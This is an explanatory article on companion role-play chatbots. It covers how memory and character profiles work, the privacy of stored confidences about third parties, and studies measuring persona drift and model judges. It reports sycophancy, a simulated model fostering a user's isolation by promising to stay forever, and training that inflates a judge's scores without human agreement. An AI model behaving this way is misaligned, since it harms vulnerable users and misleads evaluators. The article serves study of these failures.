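# Role-playing AI characters that remember their users: consistency, privacy, consent and manipulation

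## What these characters are made of

A role-playing AI character is an invented person that a language model plays in conversation. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If it receives a description of a gruff old sailor followed by a question to him, it will usually produce an answer that fits the character. Many services now keep one character going for months and store what the user says, so the sailor can use her name and ask about her family. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes such products from general assistants because they are built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task to finish.

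The best-known suppliers are companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a character as a friend, partner or confidant. General chatbots can also fill this role, and *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alongside the dedicated apps. Other users build their own companions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* notes that standing instructions are enough to turn a general model into one. On Chai, another companion app, users had created about 5 million characters by the time of Chaiverse's developer guide, *Prompt Guiding Explained*.

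How many people use such characters depends on the definition. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of adult American internet users as "AI companion users", based on YouGov interviews with 4,268 people in May 2026. That group includes anyone who uses a model for social or emotional purposes, so it is much broader than the people who talk to a named character. These users bring intimate subjects to AI, with 67% having used it for health and lifestyle advice and 31% for family issues, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to a Reuters figure cited in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

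### An invented example: Nora and Captain Vey

Nora, Captain Vey and everyone around them are invented. Nora uses a companion app to talk each evening to Vey, a retired ship's pilot, the local expert who guides ships in and out of a harbor. One night she mentions that her sister Beth has relapsed into drinking. Another night she says that she is thinking of leaving her husband. The character profile, the text that defines Vey, covers his history, traits, manner of speech, relationships and the limits of his knowledge:

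> Captain Vey is 71. He guided freighters into a cold northern harbor for thirty-four years, until his knee gave out. He is patient and dry, blunt about danger, and embarrassed by praise. He speaks in short sentences, with sea terms and no slang. He is a widower, and his daughter Ines calls him on Sundays. He knows about tides, weather and ships, and admits that he knows little about medicine or law.

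After some weeks, the app has also stored memory entries, each a single statement about Nora, Vey or the two of them together. Five invented examples follow.

| Entry | Stored statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora's sister Beth has started drinking again. | Nora said it |
| 2 | Nora is thinking of leaving her husband and has not told him. | Nora said it |
| 3 | Nora is lonely in the evenings. | The system concluded it from the hour and length of her chats |
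| 4 | Captain Vey gave up rum after he put a ferry aground in fog. | The model made it up in Vey's voice |
| 5 | Nora and Captain Vey end each evening with the time of tomorrow's high tide. | Nora suggested it |

Entries 1 to 3 belong to Nora's user profile, the app's stored description of her, although entry 1 is about Beth. Entry 3 is an inferred entry, which means Nora never said it herself. Entry 4 is odd because the character profile does not mention rum. If the app loses that entry, Vey may later tell Nora that he had a drink last night.

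### What the model receives before each reply

All of this sits outside the model. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that language models are "stateless", meaning that they retain nothing of an exchange once they have produced their output. Training fixed the model's contents before Nora arrived, and talking to it does not change them. The app around the model provides continuity by storing past exchanges, searching them when a new message comes in, and adding the matches to the text the model receives. Suppose Nora types "Beth rang. I could hear it in her voice." The app then assembles an input of five parts.

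| Part | Who or what supplies it | Nora's evening (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company, or the user in a home-made system | Stay in character; keep replies short; urge real help if someone is in danger |
| Character profile | Whoever created the character | The description of Vey |
| Retrieved memory entries | Software that searches the store | Entries 1 and 4 |
| Recent conversation | Nora and the model | The last few dozen messages |
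| New message | Nora | Her two sentences about Beth |

The model continues this text in Vey's voice. He might say that he is sorry, and that his own first month without rum was the longest of his life. To Nora it feels as though an old friend has remembered her trouble and shared one of his own. The app sent the model the two entries just before this reply, and for her next message it has to send everything again with the new exchange added. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, borrows terms from psychology for this arrangement, calling what fits into the model's input short-term memory and the store outside it long-term memory.

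Instructions and profile often form one text. The sample in Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character*, a guide for developers, requires the model to stay in character as a career coach called Joe and provides a stock sentence for when it is unsure how to respond. Chen and colleagues divide the material about a character itself into descriptions and demonstrations. Descriptions are facts and traits, such as Vey's age or his unease at praise. Demonstrations are samples of behavior, mostly dialogue, from which the model can pick up a manner that is hard to describe. Their survey treats descriptions as the foundation and demonstrations as optional, though important for a vivid character. Vey's profile has no demonstrations, and a careful author would add a few.

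All these parts must fit within the model's context window, the maximum length of its input, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Chaiverse's default window is 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and the character's description can fill at most half of it. The app cuts off the end of a description that is too long and the beginning of sample dialogue that is too long, and it removes more of the samples as the real conversation grows. If Vey's profile were too long, the app would cut the limits of his knowledge, which come last, and keep his age. Context windows have since become far larger, and Chen and colleagues already mention models that can process a whole novel. But long inputs cost money, so developers and users still have reason to choose what to include. Storychat, for instance, lets users write notes that are added to the input only when a trigger word appears in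 the conversation.

Several components together produce the person Nora knows. 爱范儿's account of Character.AI lists them: the profile determines who the character is, the base model shapes how the sentences come out, the memory system determines what returns from earlier talks, and the safety rules limit what the character may say. The company can change any of these in an update without the user's knowledge, so even a complete log of Nora's chats with Vey would not settle what he would say next. The way the underlying model behaves when nobody has assigned it a character is called the model default. During a long conversation, Vey may gradually depart from his profile, a failure known as drift.

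### Playing someone and knowing someone

Vey's fixed identity and his knowledge of Nora belong to separate lines of research. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls them role-playing, in which the model has to act as an assigned persona, and personalization, in which it has to fit its answers to the user's persona. The Future of Privacy Forum makes nearly the same distinction for policymakers, using the terms "personality" and "personalization".

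A product can play a character without remembering its users, or the reverse. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) collects company announcements that include examples of both. Meta introduced 28 characters with their own backstories in September 2023, more than a year before it announced that its assistant could remember details such as a user being vegan. Microsoft's Copilot can store a worker's preferences and working style without playing a character.

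Vey needs both personalization and role-play. Personalization lets him remember Nora's family, so he doesn't ask her every evening whether she has any brothers or sisters. Role-play makes him a charming character rather than an assistant that has stored facts about her family.

The two aims also conflict, since the character profile should stay the same while the user profile changes from one conversation to the next. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to manage both. It keeps revising a 22-part estimate of a person's traits from conversation, has a model play that person, and uses a regularly refreshed "memory anchor" to keep the portrayal consistent. Vey faces this conflict on the evening when Nora wants him to agree that her husband is worthless. Adapting to her suggests agreeing, but a patient man who is blunt about danger would probably first ask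 what happened.

Combining the two may also raise the risks of each. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that stored details help a user believe the system understands and cares for her, and that a character who seems sad when she holds something back will draw out more details to store. The Forum bases this argument on how the features work and does not measure how often users respond this way.

### Where the rest of a character comes from

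A profile of under sixty words cannot describe a whole person, and the model fills in what is missing. Chen and colleagues distinguish three types of persona by where their detail comes from. A demographic persona represents a group. The prompt "You are a mathematician" is enough to create one, because the model has learned from its training text how people write about mathematicians, including the stereotypes. A character persona is an established real or fictional figure, with detail drawn from biographies, novels or films. An individualized persona is built from data about one person and changes as more data arrive. One character can combine all three. The survey's example is Socrates as a personal philosophy tutor, a character based on ancient Greek philosophers in general and Socrates in particular, and adapted to the student through their conversations.

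The model has less to draw on for Captain Vey than for Socrates. "Retired ship's pilot" calls up a type, but no one has written about Vey as Plato wrote about Socrates. The model has only Vey's profile and whatever it has improvised since, such as the detail about the rum. The individual data are Nora's. Chen and colleagues put two different uses of such data in one class. A "digital clone" imitates the person the data describe, while a personal assistant or companion serves that person. Vey is a companion, so he uses Nora's data to know her and should not come to resemble her.

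Lin and colleagues link each source to a typical error. Characters based on group descriptions tend to become caricatures. With an established character, the model invents plausible but wrong details where its knowledge runs out. The record of a real individual goes out of date unless it is updated as the person changes. Vey could therefore speak in seafaring clichés, mention a second daughter who is not in the profile, or sympathize with Nora over a husband she made peace with in the spring.

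### Whether a fact belongs where it goes

Beth has no account with the app. She is a third party, described in the conversation but taking no part in it. Secrecy is a poor standard for judging what happens to her, because people have always needed to talk about their sisters. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers another. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that follows the legitimate norms of the social setting. Telling someone else's information violates their privacy only when it breaches those norms. In an example close to Nora's case, people feel angry or disappointed when a good friend passes on the details of their troubled marriage.

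A fully stated norm has five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The fourth parameter is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the familiar one, and others include "in confidence", "with notice" and "required by law". Nissenbaum wants all five specified because a description that omits one is ambiguous. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which applies the theory to companies that refer users to the authorities, concludes that changing any one parameter creates a different flow that needs its own justification. Beth's relapse passes through at least three flows, all of them invented.

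| Parameter | Beth tells Nora | Nora tells Captain Vey | The app reuses entry 1 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Beth | Beth | Beth |
| Sender | Beth | Nora | The app |
| Recipient | Her sister | Vey, as Nora sees it; also the company | Whoever is looking at Nora's screen |
| Type of information | Health and family trouble | The same | The same, cut down to one sentence |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | For advice that evening; Beth has not agreed | Available in any conversation until someone deletes it |

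A user chatting with an AI is usually both the sender and the subject of the information. Here Nora is sharing information about Beth, and Nora's consent to the app's terms does not count as Beth's. If the app reveals the relapse in a setting where it does not belong, that is a leak, even if Nora was happy to type it.

Some evidence supports the double entry under "Recipient". Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT. Six thought mainly of the assistant as the recipient and found it freer or easier to confide in than people. Three thought mainly of the company and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. Memory changed the transmission principle, because what someone had said once, for one purpose, became available in every later conversation.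 Seven participants welcomed this because it spared them repetition. But the assistants also brought up stored facts where they were not wanted, and sometimes attributed them to the wrong person. One participant, who did research for clients, found the assistant treating a client's details as the participant's own. In the same way, a note about Beth's drinking could become a note about Nora's. Twelve interviews about disability and general assistants cannot show how common this is on companion apps.

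A larger experiment fits the theory less well. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an outside organization received their chats. The researchers varied seven features at random. Respondents found the sharing more appropriate when it involved informed consent, anonymization or the removal of identifying details. The recipient, the purpose, the location and the kind of content had no detectable effect, although contextual integrity suggests that people would judge sharing with a hospital differently from sharing with a technology company. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to such sharing whoever the recipient is. Because every scenario concerned the respondent's own chats, the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a character that repeats a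 sister's secret.

Inferred entries are harder to classify. Nissenbaum retells a story about a priest who mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest greets the priest warmly and reveals that he was that first penitent. Neither has named the murderer, but anyone who heard both now knows who it is. Entry 3 came about in a similar way. Nora supplied only the times and lengths of her chats, and the app now holds a conclusion about her loneliness. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the raw facts are sufficient for what someone infers from them. They hardly could be for Nora, since she would expect an app to record when she logs in but not to store a judgment about her.

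Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects to the theory on other grounds, warning that as a legal standard it would systematically favor data-hungry corporations. Nissenbaum's own account gives this worry some support. She presumes in favor of entrenched norms, and she grants that critics may see those norms as the work of the powerful. If enough apps store everything, storing everything becomes normal. Her answer is to test the norm itself as well, by weighing the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Confiding in Captain Vey has a purpose too, and Nora may well stop mentioning Beth once she learns where the sentence about Beth can go.

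## Testing whether a character stays the same

When a user complains that a character is no longer himself, she may mean any of four things. The character may get a fact about his own life wrong, speak differently, or profess different values. He may also get all of that right but make a choice that the person described in his profile would not make. The table gives an invented example of each failure for Captain Vey.

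| Kind of consistency | What the profile requires | Vey's failure (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the character | He is a widower | "My wife has the kettle on." |
| Manner of speech | Short sentences, sea terms, no slang | "That sounds super tough, Nora! Here are five strategies for supporting a loved one." |
| Values | He is blunt about danger | Nora asks what a pilot owes a ship's crew. "Good cheer. Keep bad news to yourself." |
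| Choices under pressure | He is blunt about danger | Nora, in tears, says she is about to drive to Beth's through freezing fog. "Follow your heart." |

The last two failures violate the same line of the profile. Vey may explain well why a pilot must speak up about danger when the conversation is calm, then fail to speak up when Nora is upset and wants him to agree. So a tester who only asks him questions will learn about his facts, manner and professed values, but very little about his choices.

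### Asking the same questions again

A simple way to detect drift is to ask a character the same questions at intervals and measure how much its answers change. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) quantifies drift this way. One model plays a client with an assigned profile, and another model responds to it. Before the conversation begins, the client answers three questions about the principles behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. At set turns, a separate copy of the client model receives the profile and the conversation so far, then answers the same questions. The copy's answers never enter the conversation, so the test doesn't disturb it.

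An embedding model then converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The drift score compares the direction of each later answer with that of the first:

> drift at turn *t* = 1 − cosine(first answer, answer at turn *t*)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Drift therefore runs from 0 to 2.

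Suppose a tester asks Vey how he copes with stress. Each vector in this invented example has two numbers, while a real one has hundreds or thousands. Each also has length 1, so its cosine with the first answer is its first number.

| Turn | Vey's answer (invented) | Vector | Cosine | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Slow the engines. Wait for the fog to lift." | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | "Ease her back and wait." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
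| 10 | "I wait, and I talk it over with someone." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 15 | "I practice mindfulness and reach out to my support network." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Luo and Laban summarize a whole conversation by the area under the drift curve. Between two measurements, that area is the average of the two drift values times the number of turns between them. For Vey, the total is 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.2. It is better to look at the curve as well, because the total can mislead. If Vey had jumped to 0.20 by turn 5 and stayed there, he would have scored 2.5, which is worse, even though he would have settled down, whereas in the first case he is still getting further from his profile.

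The score has other limitations. It measures distance from the first answer, not from the profile, so if Vey starts out wrong and stays wrong, the score is still a perfect 0. It also assumes that paraphrases have nearly the same embedding. If they don't, the score will show a change when only the wording is different. It can also miss a contradiction, because two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have similar embeddings. And three general questions about values, stress and motivation won't detect changes in biographical facts, such as whom Vey is married to.

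Luo and Laban's own data show that conversations can change a lot while the drift scores barely move. They compared two ways of presenting the earlier conversation to the model. When GPT-4o-mini played both parts, human annotators found "echoing", where a speaker takes over the other's role (for example, the client starts giving advice), in 82% of the conversations they sampled with the standard method and in none with the improved one. The three drift scores fell by only 0.024 to 0.042, differences that were statistically significant but too small to suggest that most of the original conversations contained a swap of roles.

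### Taking the profile away

A character can also stay in character because the model would have behaved that way without his profile. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* by removing the profile when the character had to choose.

The study used 40 stories, 20 of them English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. The researchers checked that none of the tested models recognized them. Software stopped each story somewhat past the middle and wrote profiles of the main characters from the part before that point. In each replay, a single model played all the main characters from there, with nothing steering the plot. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each replayed every story once, for a total of 240 replays with a median length of eighteen rounds.

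At five points in each replay, a separate copy of each character was interviewed inside the story. It answered nine questions about its knowledge, relationships and traits, each in two wordings, and a judge model deducted points from 100 for every contradiction of the profile. By this measure the characters stayed the same, with averages for knowledge, relationships and traits all between 87 and 96 and a median drift of zero over a replay for all six models.

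The judge also picked out 3,846 decision points, moments when a character made a choice with consequences. It placed each action on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by force, threat, theft or deception. Each decision received three labels:

- The actual label describes what the character did.
- The implied set is what the profile calls for. The judge chose it from the profile and the situation, without seeing the action, and could add one neighboring label if the profile clearly supported it.
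- The no-persona label describes what the model did when the software replayed the moment with the profile replaced by "You are a character in this story." The name, the location, the factual memories and the history of the scene all stayed. This is the model default in that situation.

Two measures follow from these labels. Adherence is the share of decisions in which the actual label falls within the implied set. Efficacy is the share in which the actual label falls within that set and the no-persona label is different, so the profile seems to have changed the decision. In one story, a restorer called Caspar is trapped in a manor, and its owner orders him and his companion into separate rooms. His profile calls for open opposition, and he refuses to leave her. Without the profile, the same model has him walk toward the room as directed while looking for exits. His refusal therefore counts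 toward both measures.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculated adherence and efficacy from the 2,824 decisions made by characters that had passed the interviews. Adherence was high, from 0.80 to 0.86. Efficacy was 0.16 to 0.18 for five of the models and 0.07 for Gemini, so the profile visibly changed fewer than one choice in five. Of every 100 decisions by Claude's characters, 83 fitted the profile, but the model made the same kind of choice without the profile in 67 of those, so the profile changed 16.

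The default choice was weaker than the profile's at one decision in six and stronger at one in ten. The tendency toward weaker choices added up over a whole story. Of the 40 original stories, 39 resolve their central conflict, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses.

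The interviews did not reveal this. A noblewoman named Isolde has a profile that puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In the replay by Claude, she affirmed this at every interview and scored 100 for traits, but she backed down at a moment that called for force, just as the model did without her profile. Across all characters, the correlation between the interview score for traits and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to +0.09 depending on the model. A tester can therefore learn almost nothing from how well a character describes himself about how far the profile governs what he does.

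The figure of one in five is uncertain because removing the profile at one moment leaves in place the history that the character produced with it, and that history still influences the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of choices that the profile changed, and adherence as an upper bound. For Claude, the true share could lie anywhere from 16% to 83%. The labels are also too coarse to capture some of the profile's effects. If Vey growls "Stay off that road" and the bare model politely urges Nora not to drive, both count as opposing her, although only one sounds like Vey. Chance can instead make the profile's effect look larger, since running the same moment twice can produce two different labels even with the profile in place.

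GPT-5.5 also played all 40 stories from the start with no profiles, which avoids the problem of the history. Of these stories, 27 ended in a standstill, compared with 24 when it had profiles. So the tendency to wait does seem to come from the model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied scenes among several fictional characters and say they did not measure companion chatbots, but their method would be easy to apply to them. A developer could take the evening when Nora wants to drive through the fog, send the same input with Vey's profile removed, and compare the two replies. If both tell her to stay at home, Vey's bluntness about danger has not really been tested yet.

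### Scoring a whole conversation

Interviews and decision points each test a single moment, but some failures only appear across many replies. Suppose Vey ends every message with "And how did that sit with you?" Any single reply looks attentive, but after the tenth Nora will notice the formula. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure. A second model plays the user for ten turns, and a judge model reads the whole session and scores it from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including role consistency.

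The judge starts from a score of 3, a bare pass, and needs evidence to change it. On role consistency, it deducts points if the character slips into a generic AI tone, contradicts his values, gives up his position when provoked, or uses his verbal habits only occasionally. It can score above 3 only if the character shows depth and stays steady under pressure. The rubric covers manner, values and choices, so it is broader than the drift score but harder to apply.

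To check the judge, three annotators each held 50-turn conversations with five models playing eight characters. On role consistency, the judge ranked pairs of models in the same order as the annotators 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its scores were off by an average of about 1.3 points on the five-point scale. Scoring replies one at a time matched the annotators' order for only 43% of pairs, so reading the whole session helps.

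In a larger comparison, the judge also scored some models far higher than people did. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.35, while human raters gave it 3.24. The human raters' favorite, a specialized role-playing model called Doubao-1.5-pro-character, got only 3.96 from the judge. Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to model judges preferring writing that resembles their own. The judge may prefer the polished style that general assistants share. Simple favoritism toward its own model family can't explain the scores, because the judge was a Gemini model and ranked Gemini-3-pro below Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek.

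The bias matters most when developers train on the scores. The judge gave 4.46 to a version of the researchers' own model trained directly against it, and 4.28 to a version trained on stored comparisons. Human raters gave them 3.35 and 3.37 respectively, so the extra training raised the judge's score without raising the human one.

Another test puts the character in a social scene and observes how it behaves. For *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) derived 1,000 profiles of ordinary people from anonymized blog posts. A controlling model writes a scene around each profile. In one, a dancer at a barbershop can't decide whether to cut off her long hair while a friend urges her on. The model under test plays the dancer, and another model plays everyone else. Three judge models then score eight aspects of the performance, including accurate knowledge, stable personality and staying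 in character. If their scores differ too much, each judge defends its score with evidence, and a fourth model decides.

The scenes bring out behavior that an interview would miss, but they are poorly suited to detecting drift. The controlling model ends a scene once the character has shown enough of her background, personality, values, interests and experiences. If she shows all this early, the scene ends before any later drift can appear.

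The panel's overall scores had a correlation of 0.683 with human ratings, so they account for a little under half of the variation in those ratings. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.669 and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, only 0.330. The panel beat every single judge on only four of the eight aspects, which is mixed support for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that it agrees with people more consistently than single judges do. On coherent behavior over time, the aspect closest to drift, the panel's correlation was 0.419, against Qwen's 0.542. A panel does protect a developer from picking one bad judge. In a small comparison, DeepSeek-R1 gave four quite different models almost identical scores, from 4.46 to 4.50, while Qwen's scores ranged from 3.33 to 3.92.

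### When to trust a model judge

Nearly every number in this field comes from one model grading another. These judges do fairly well on narrow questions. The *ANIMASK* judge matched the human majority on 88 of 100 answers about whether a character had a fact that only another character should know. On echoing, Luo and Laban's judge agreed with people 86% of the time in the standard conversations. But in the improved ones, where people found no echoing, it still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. A rare failure will therefore look more common than it is unless someone checks the conversations the judge flags. *From Facts to Insights* (2026), which tests role-playing systems with memory, reports one of the best results. GPT-5.1's scores on 200 sampled queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88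 with each other.

Overall impressions are harder for models to judge. *CPO* (2025) had models choose the better of two role-play conversations. The best model matched the human choice in 73.9% of the cases where all five annotators agreed, and did worse where they were divided. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a model scored long dialogues on a five-point scale. Its score was within one point of a human annotator's 94% of the time, which is a loose standard on such a short scale, and exactly the same 64% of the time.

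Human labels are not a fully reliable standard either. In *ANIMASK*, the three annotators, who were also the researchers, often disagreed about which label a profile called for. Their agreement was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority label was 0.54. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. This is a low bar, since a majority label is more stable than any one person's. When they recalculated efficacy from the human labels on a sample weighted toward difficult cases, it was 0.18, compared with 0.25 from the judge. If the judge errs in the same direction elsewhere, profiles change even fewer choices than the main results suggest.

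*PersonaEval* (2025) tested a more basic skill, whether a judge can tell from context which character is speaking, and concluded that models were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play. It found that reasoning ability mattered more than role-play training, so current models probably do better. *DynSess* used more recent judges, which still put many pairs in the wrong order. For Vey, a sensible tester would have a model check hundreds of conversations for a living wife or a sudden list of tips, and have people read a sample before deciding whether he still seems like the same man.

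### Eight rounds or no drift at all

The steady interview results in *ANIMASK* appear to contradict a well-known finding that characters drift within eight rounds of conversation, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still cites in its review of the problem. The finding comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), in which two chatbots talked to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) identifies the drifting model as LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023. One possible explanation for the difference is that newer models may have solved the problem.

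The measures were also very different. The 2024 experiment checked whether a chatbot still obeyed its instructions, sometimes with a strict test such as a program that checks whether a reply is in French. *ANIMASK*'s judge looked for contradictions of a long profile. It would catch Vey having a living wife, but it could easily miss his sentences growing longer. The profile's position may also have helped. *ANIMASK*'s software puts it after the history of the scene, whereas a chatbot's instructions usually come first, followed by an ever longer conversation.

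Still, the interviews could detect drift. When GPT-5.5 played the stories without profiles, its characters' trait scores fell by thirteen points between the first interview and the last. With profiles, every model's average ended within five points of where it began. The stability is therefore real, at least in what characters say about themselves. The absolute scores are less informative, because the median trait score was 90 even without a profile, evidently because the story so far reveals much of who a character is.

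Newer models do drift under other measures. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 recent models from ten organizations through long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mostly in how they identified themselves and in their tone. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The models were acting as their ordinary assistant selves, not as invented characters. Drift also depends on the subject of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models moved furthest from their usual persona in conversations about emotional troubles and philosophy, and barely moved during coding. Nora's evening conversations are much closer to the first kind than to coding.

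None of these studies put LLaMA-2 and a 2026 model through the same test, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to better models. *ContextEcho* shows that better models cannot be the whole explanation. Most plausibly, a current model with a full profile will keep giving the right answers about who it is, but its manner can still slip and its choices will stay close to the model's default. Vey will probably remember that he is a widower. He is more likely to fail Nora by becoming wordy, or by softening when the night of the fog comes up. Nora has also been talking to him for months, whereas the longest conversations *DynSess* tested ran to 50 turns.

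## Keeping a character the same

Researchers have proposed three main causes of drift. The profile may receive a shrinking share of the model's attention, the character may revert to the model's default behavior, or the model may adapt to whatever the user seems to want. The remedy depends on the cause. If Vey's profile has lost influence after weeks of conversation, repeating it should restore his character. If the model tends to agree with Nora, it can still make Vey too gentle with her even when the whole profile is in its context.

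### Fading, falling back and giving in

Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so the profile must share that total with every new message. Suppose Vey's profile takes up 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly. The profile gets 20% of the attention in an input of 500 tokens, but only 1% in an input of 10,000. Real models do not spread attention evenly, but the profile still shares the total with more tokens as the conversation grows.

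This explanation, called attention decay, comes from Li and colleagues, who found in a 2024 experiment that LLaMA-2-70B drifted within eight rounds. Their remedy, split-softmax, guarantees the opening instructions a minimum share of attention however long the conversation gets, according to the review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Much of the work on remedies is still based on this explanation.

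A model's drift toward its default style is easiest to see when no person is involved. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. Different models' debates began alike, but each model's debates ended in a distinct style. The endings were much the same when the debates were repeated and when neither copy had a side to defend. The paper also scores each model by comparing the distance to the nearest other model's endings with the spread of the model's own. Every model scored above 1, but this adds little evidence that the styles are distinct, because two groups of endings that overlapped completely and had equal spread would score 2.

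When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The choice of model may therefore affect how consistent a character stays. Nora is a person, so these debates between models cannot show how much her way of talking would influence Vey.

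Language models are known to give in to users, a tendency called sycophancy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* attributes it to training that rewards socially desirable answers, and notes that more context from the user can make a model more agreeable. Sycophancy should do the most harm to characters who are meant to be difficult. Vey should stay patient, but his bluntness about danger is more at risk because it conflicts with this training.

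### Inside the model

Emotional conversation can also push a model away from its default, which is the opposite of what the debates would suggest. *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, traces this movement inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates a model acting as its ordinary assistant self from one playing somebody else:

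1. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each of 275 roles, among them a consultant, a jester and a ghost. That gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A judge model removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role.
3. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, and separately for answers the model gave as itself.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the ordinary assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

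They then pushed the activations along this direction to check that it affects behavior. When told to be an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen normally named Alibaba. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. A much stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model without any pushing. The model stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or practical instructions, which is why coding conversations barely moved it. It moved away when users confessed distress, demanded that it describe its inner experience, or asked for a particular voice, as they often do in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

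The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This looks more like a reaction to what the user has just said than gradual fading, although that message also depends on the conversation before it.

The movement can do harm. In one simulated conversation, Qwen promised to stay forever with a user who was withdrawing from everyone else, and it did not encourage other contact. The researchers limited such movement with "activation capping", which despite its name sets a minimum:

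> h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is how far *h* extends along that axis, and τ is the minimum. For example, if there are two activations, *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 3, then activations of (5, 2) extend 5 along the axis and stay the same. Activations of (1, 2) extend only 1, so the formula raises them to (3, 2). The second number doesn't change because it stands for everything unrelated to the axis.

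The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on prompts that give the model a role likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of general ability did not drop overall. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the withdrawn user, Qwen still offered support but suggested contact with other people.

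Capping steadies the default assistant, but Vey is supposed to be a different character. The drift tests gave the models no character to play. A capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in illegal insider information, but it refused the broker's shadier business or suggested legal alternatives. A capped Vey would probably still call himself a pilot, and he might be quicker to ask Nora who else she could talk to. He would probably also sound more like a consultant, since consultants are near the assistant end of the axis and hermits and bards are far from it. The study did not measure whether capping preserves an assigned character's manner or history.

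Distance from the assistant is also only a rough guide to how harmful a role is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. For a companion, it might make more sense to compute a direction from good examples of Vey and set a minimum along that direction. The arithmetic would be the same, but the idea is untested here.

### Reminding the model

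The app already sends Vey's profile with every message, often at the top of the input. A reminder puts the profile, or a pointer to it, beside the message the model is about to answer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, tested when to add a reminder and what it should contain.

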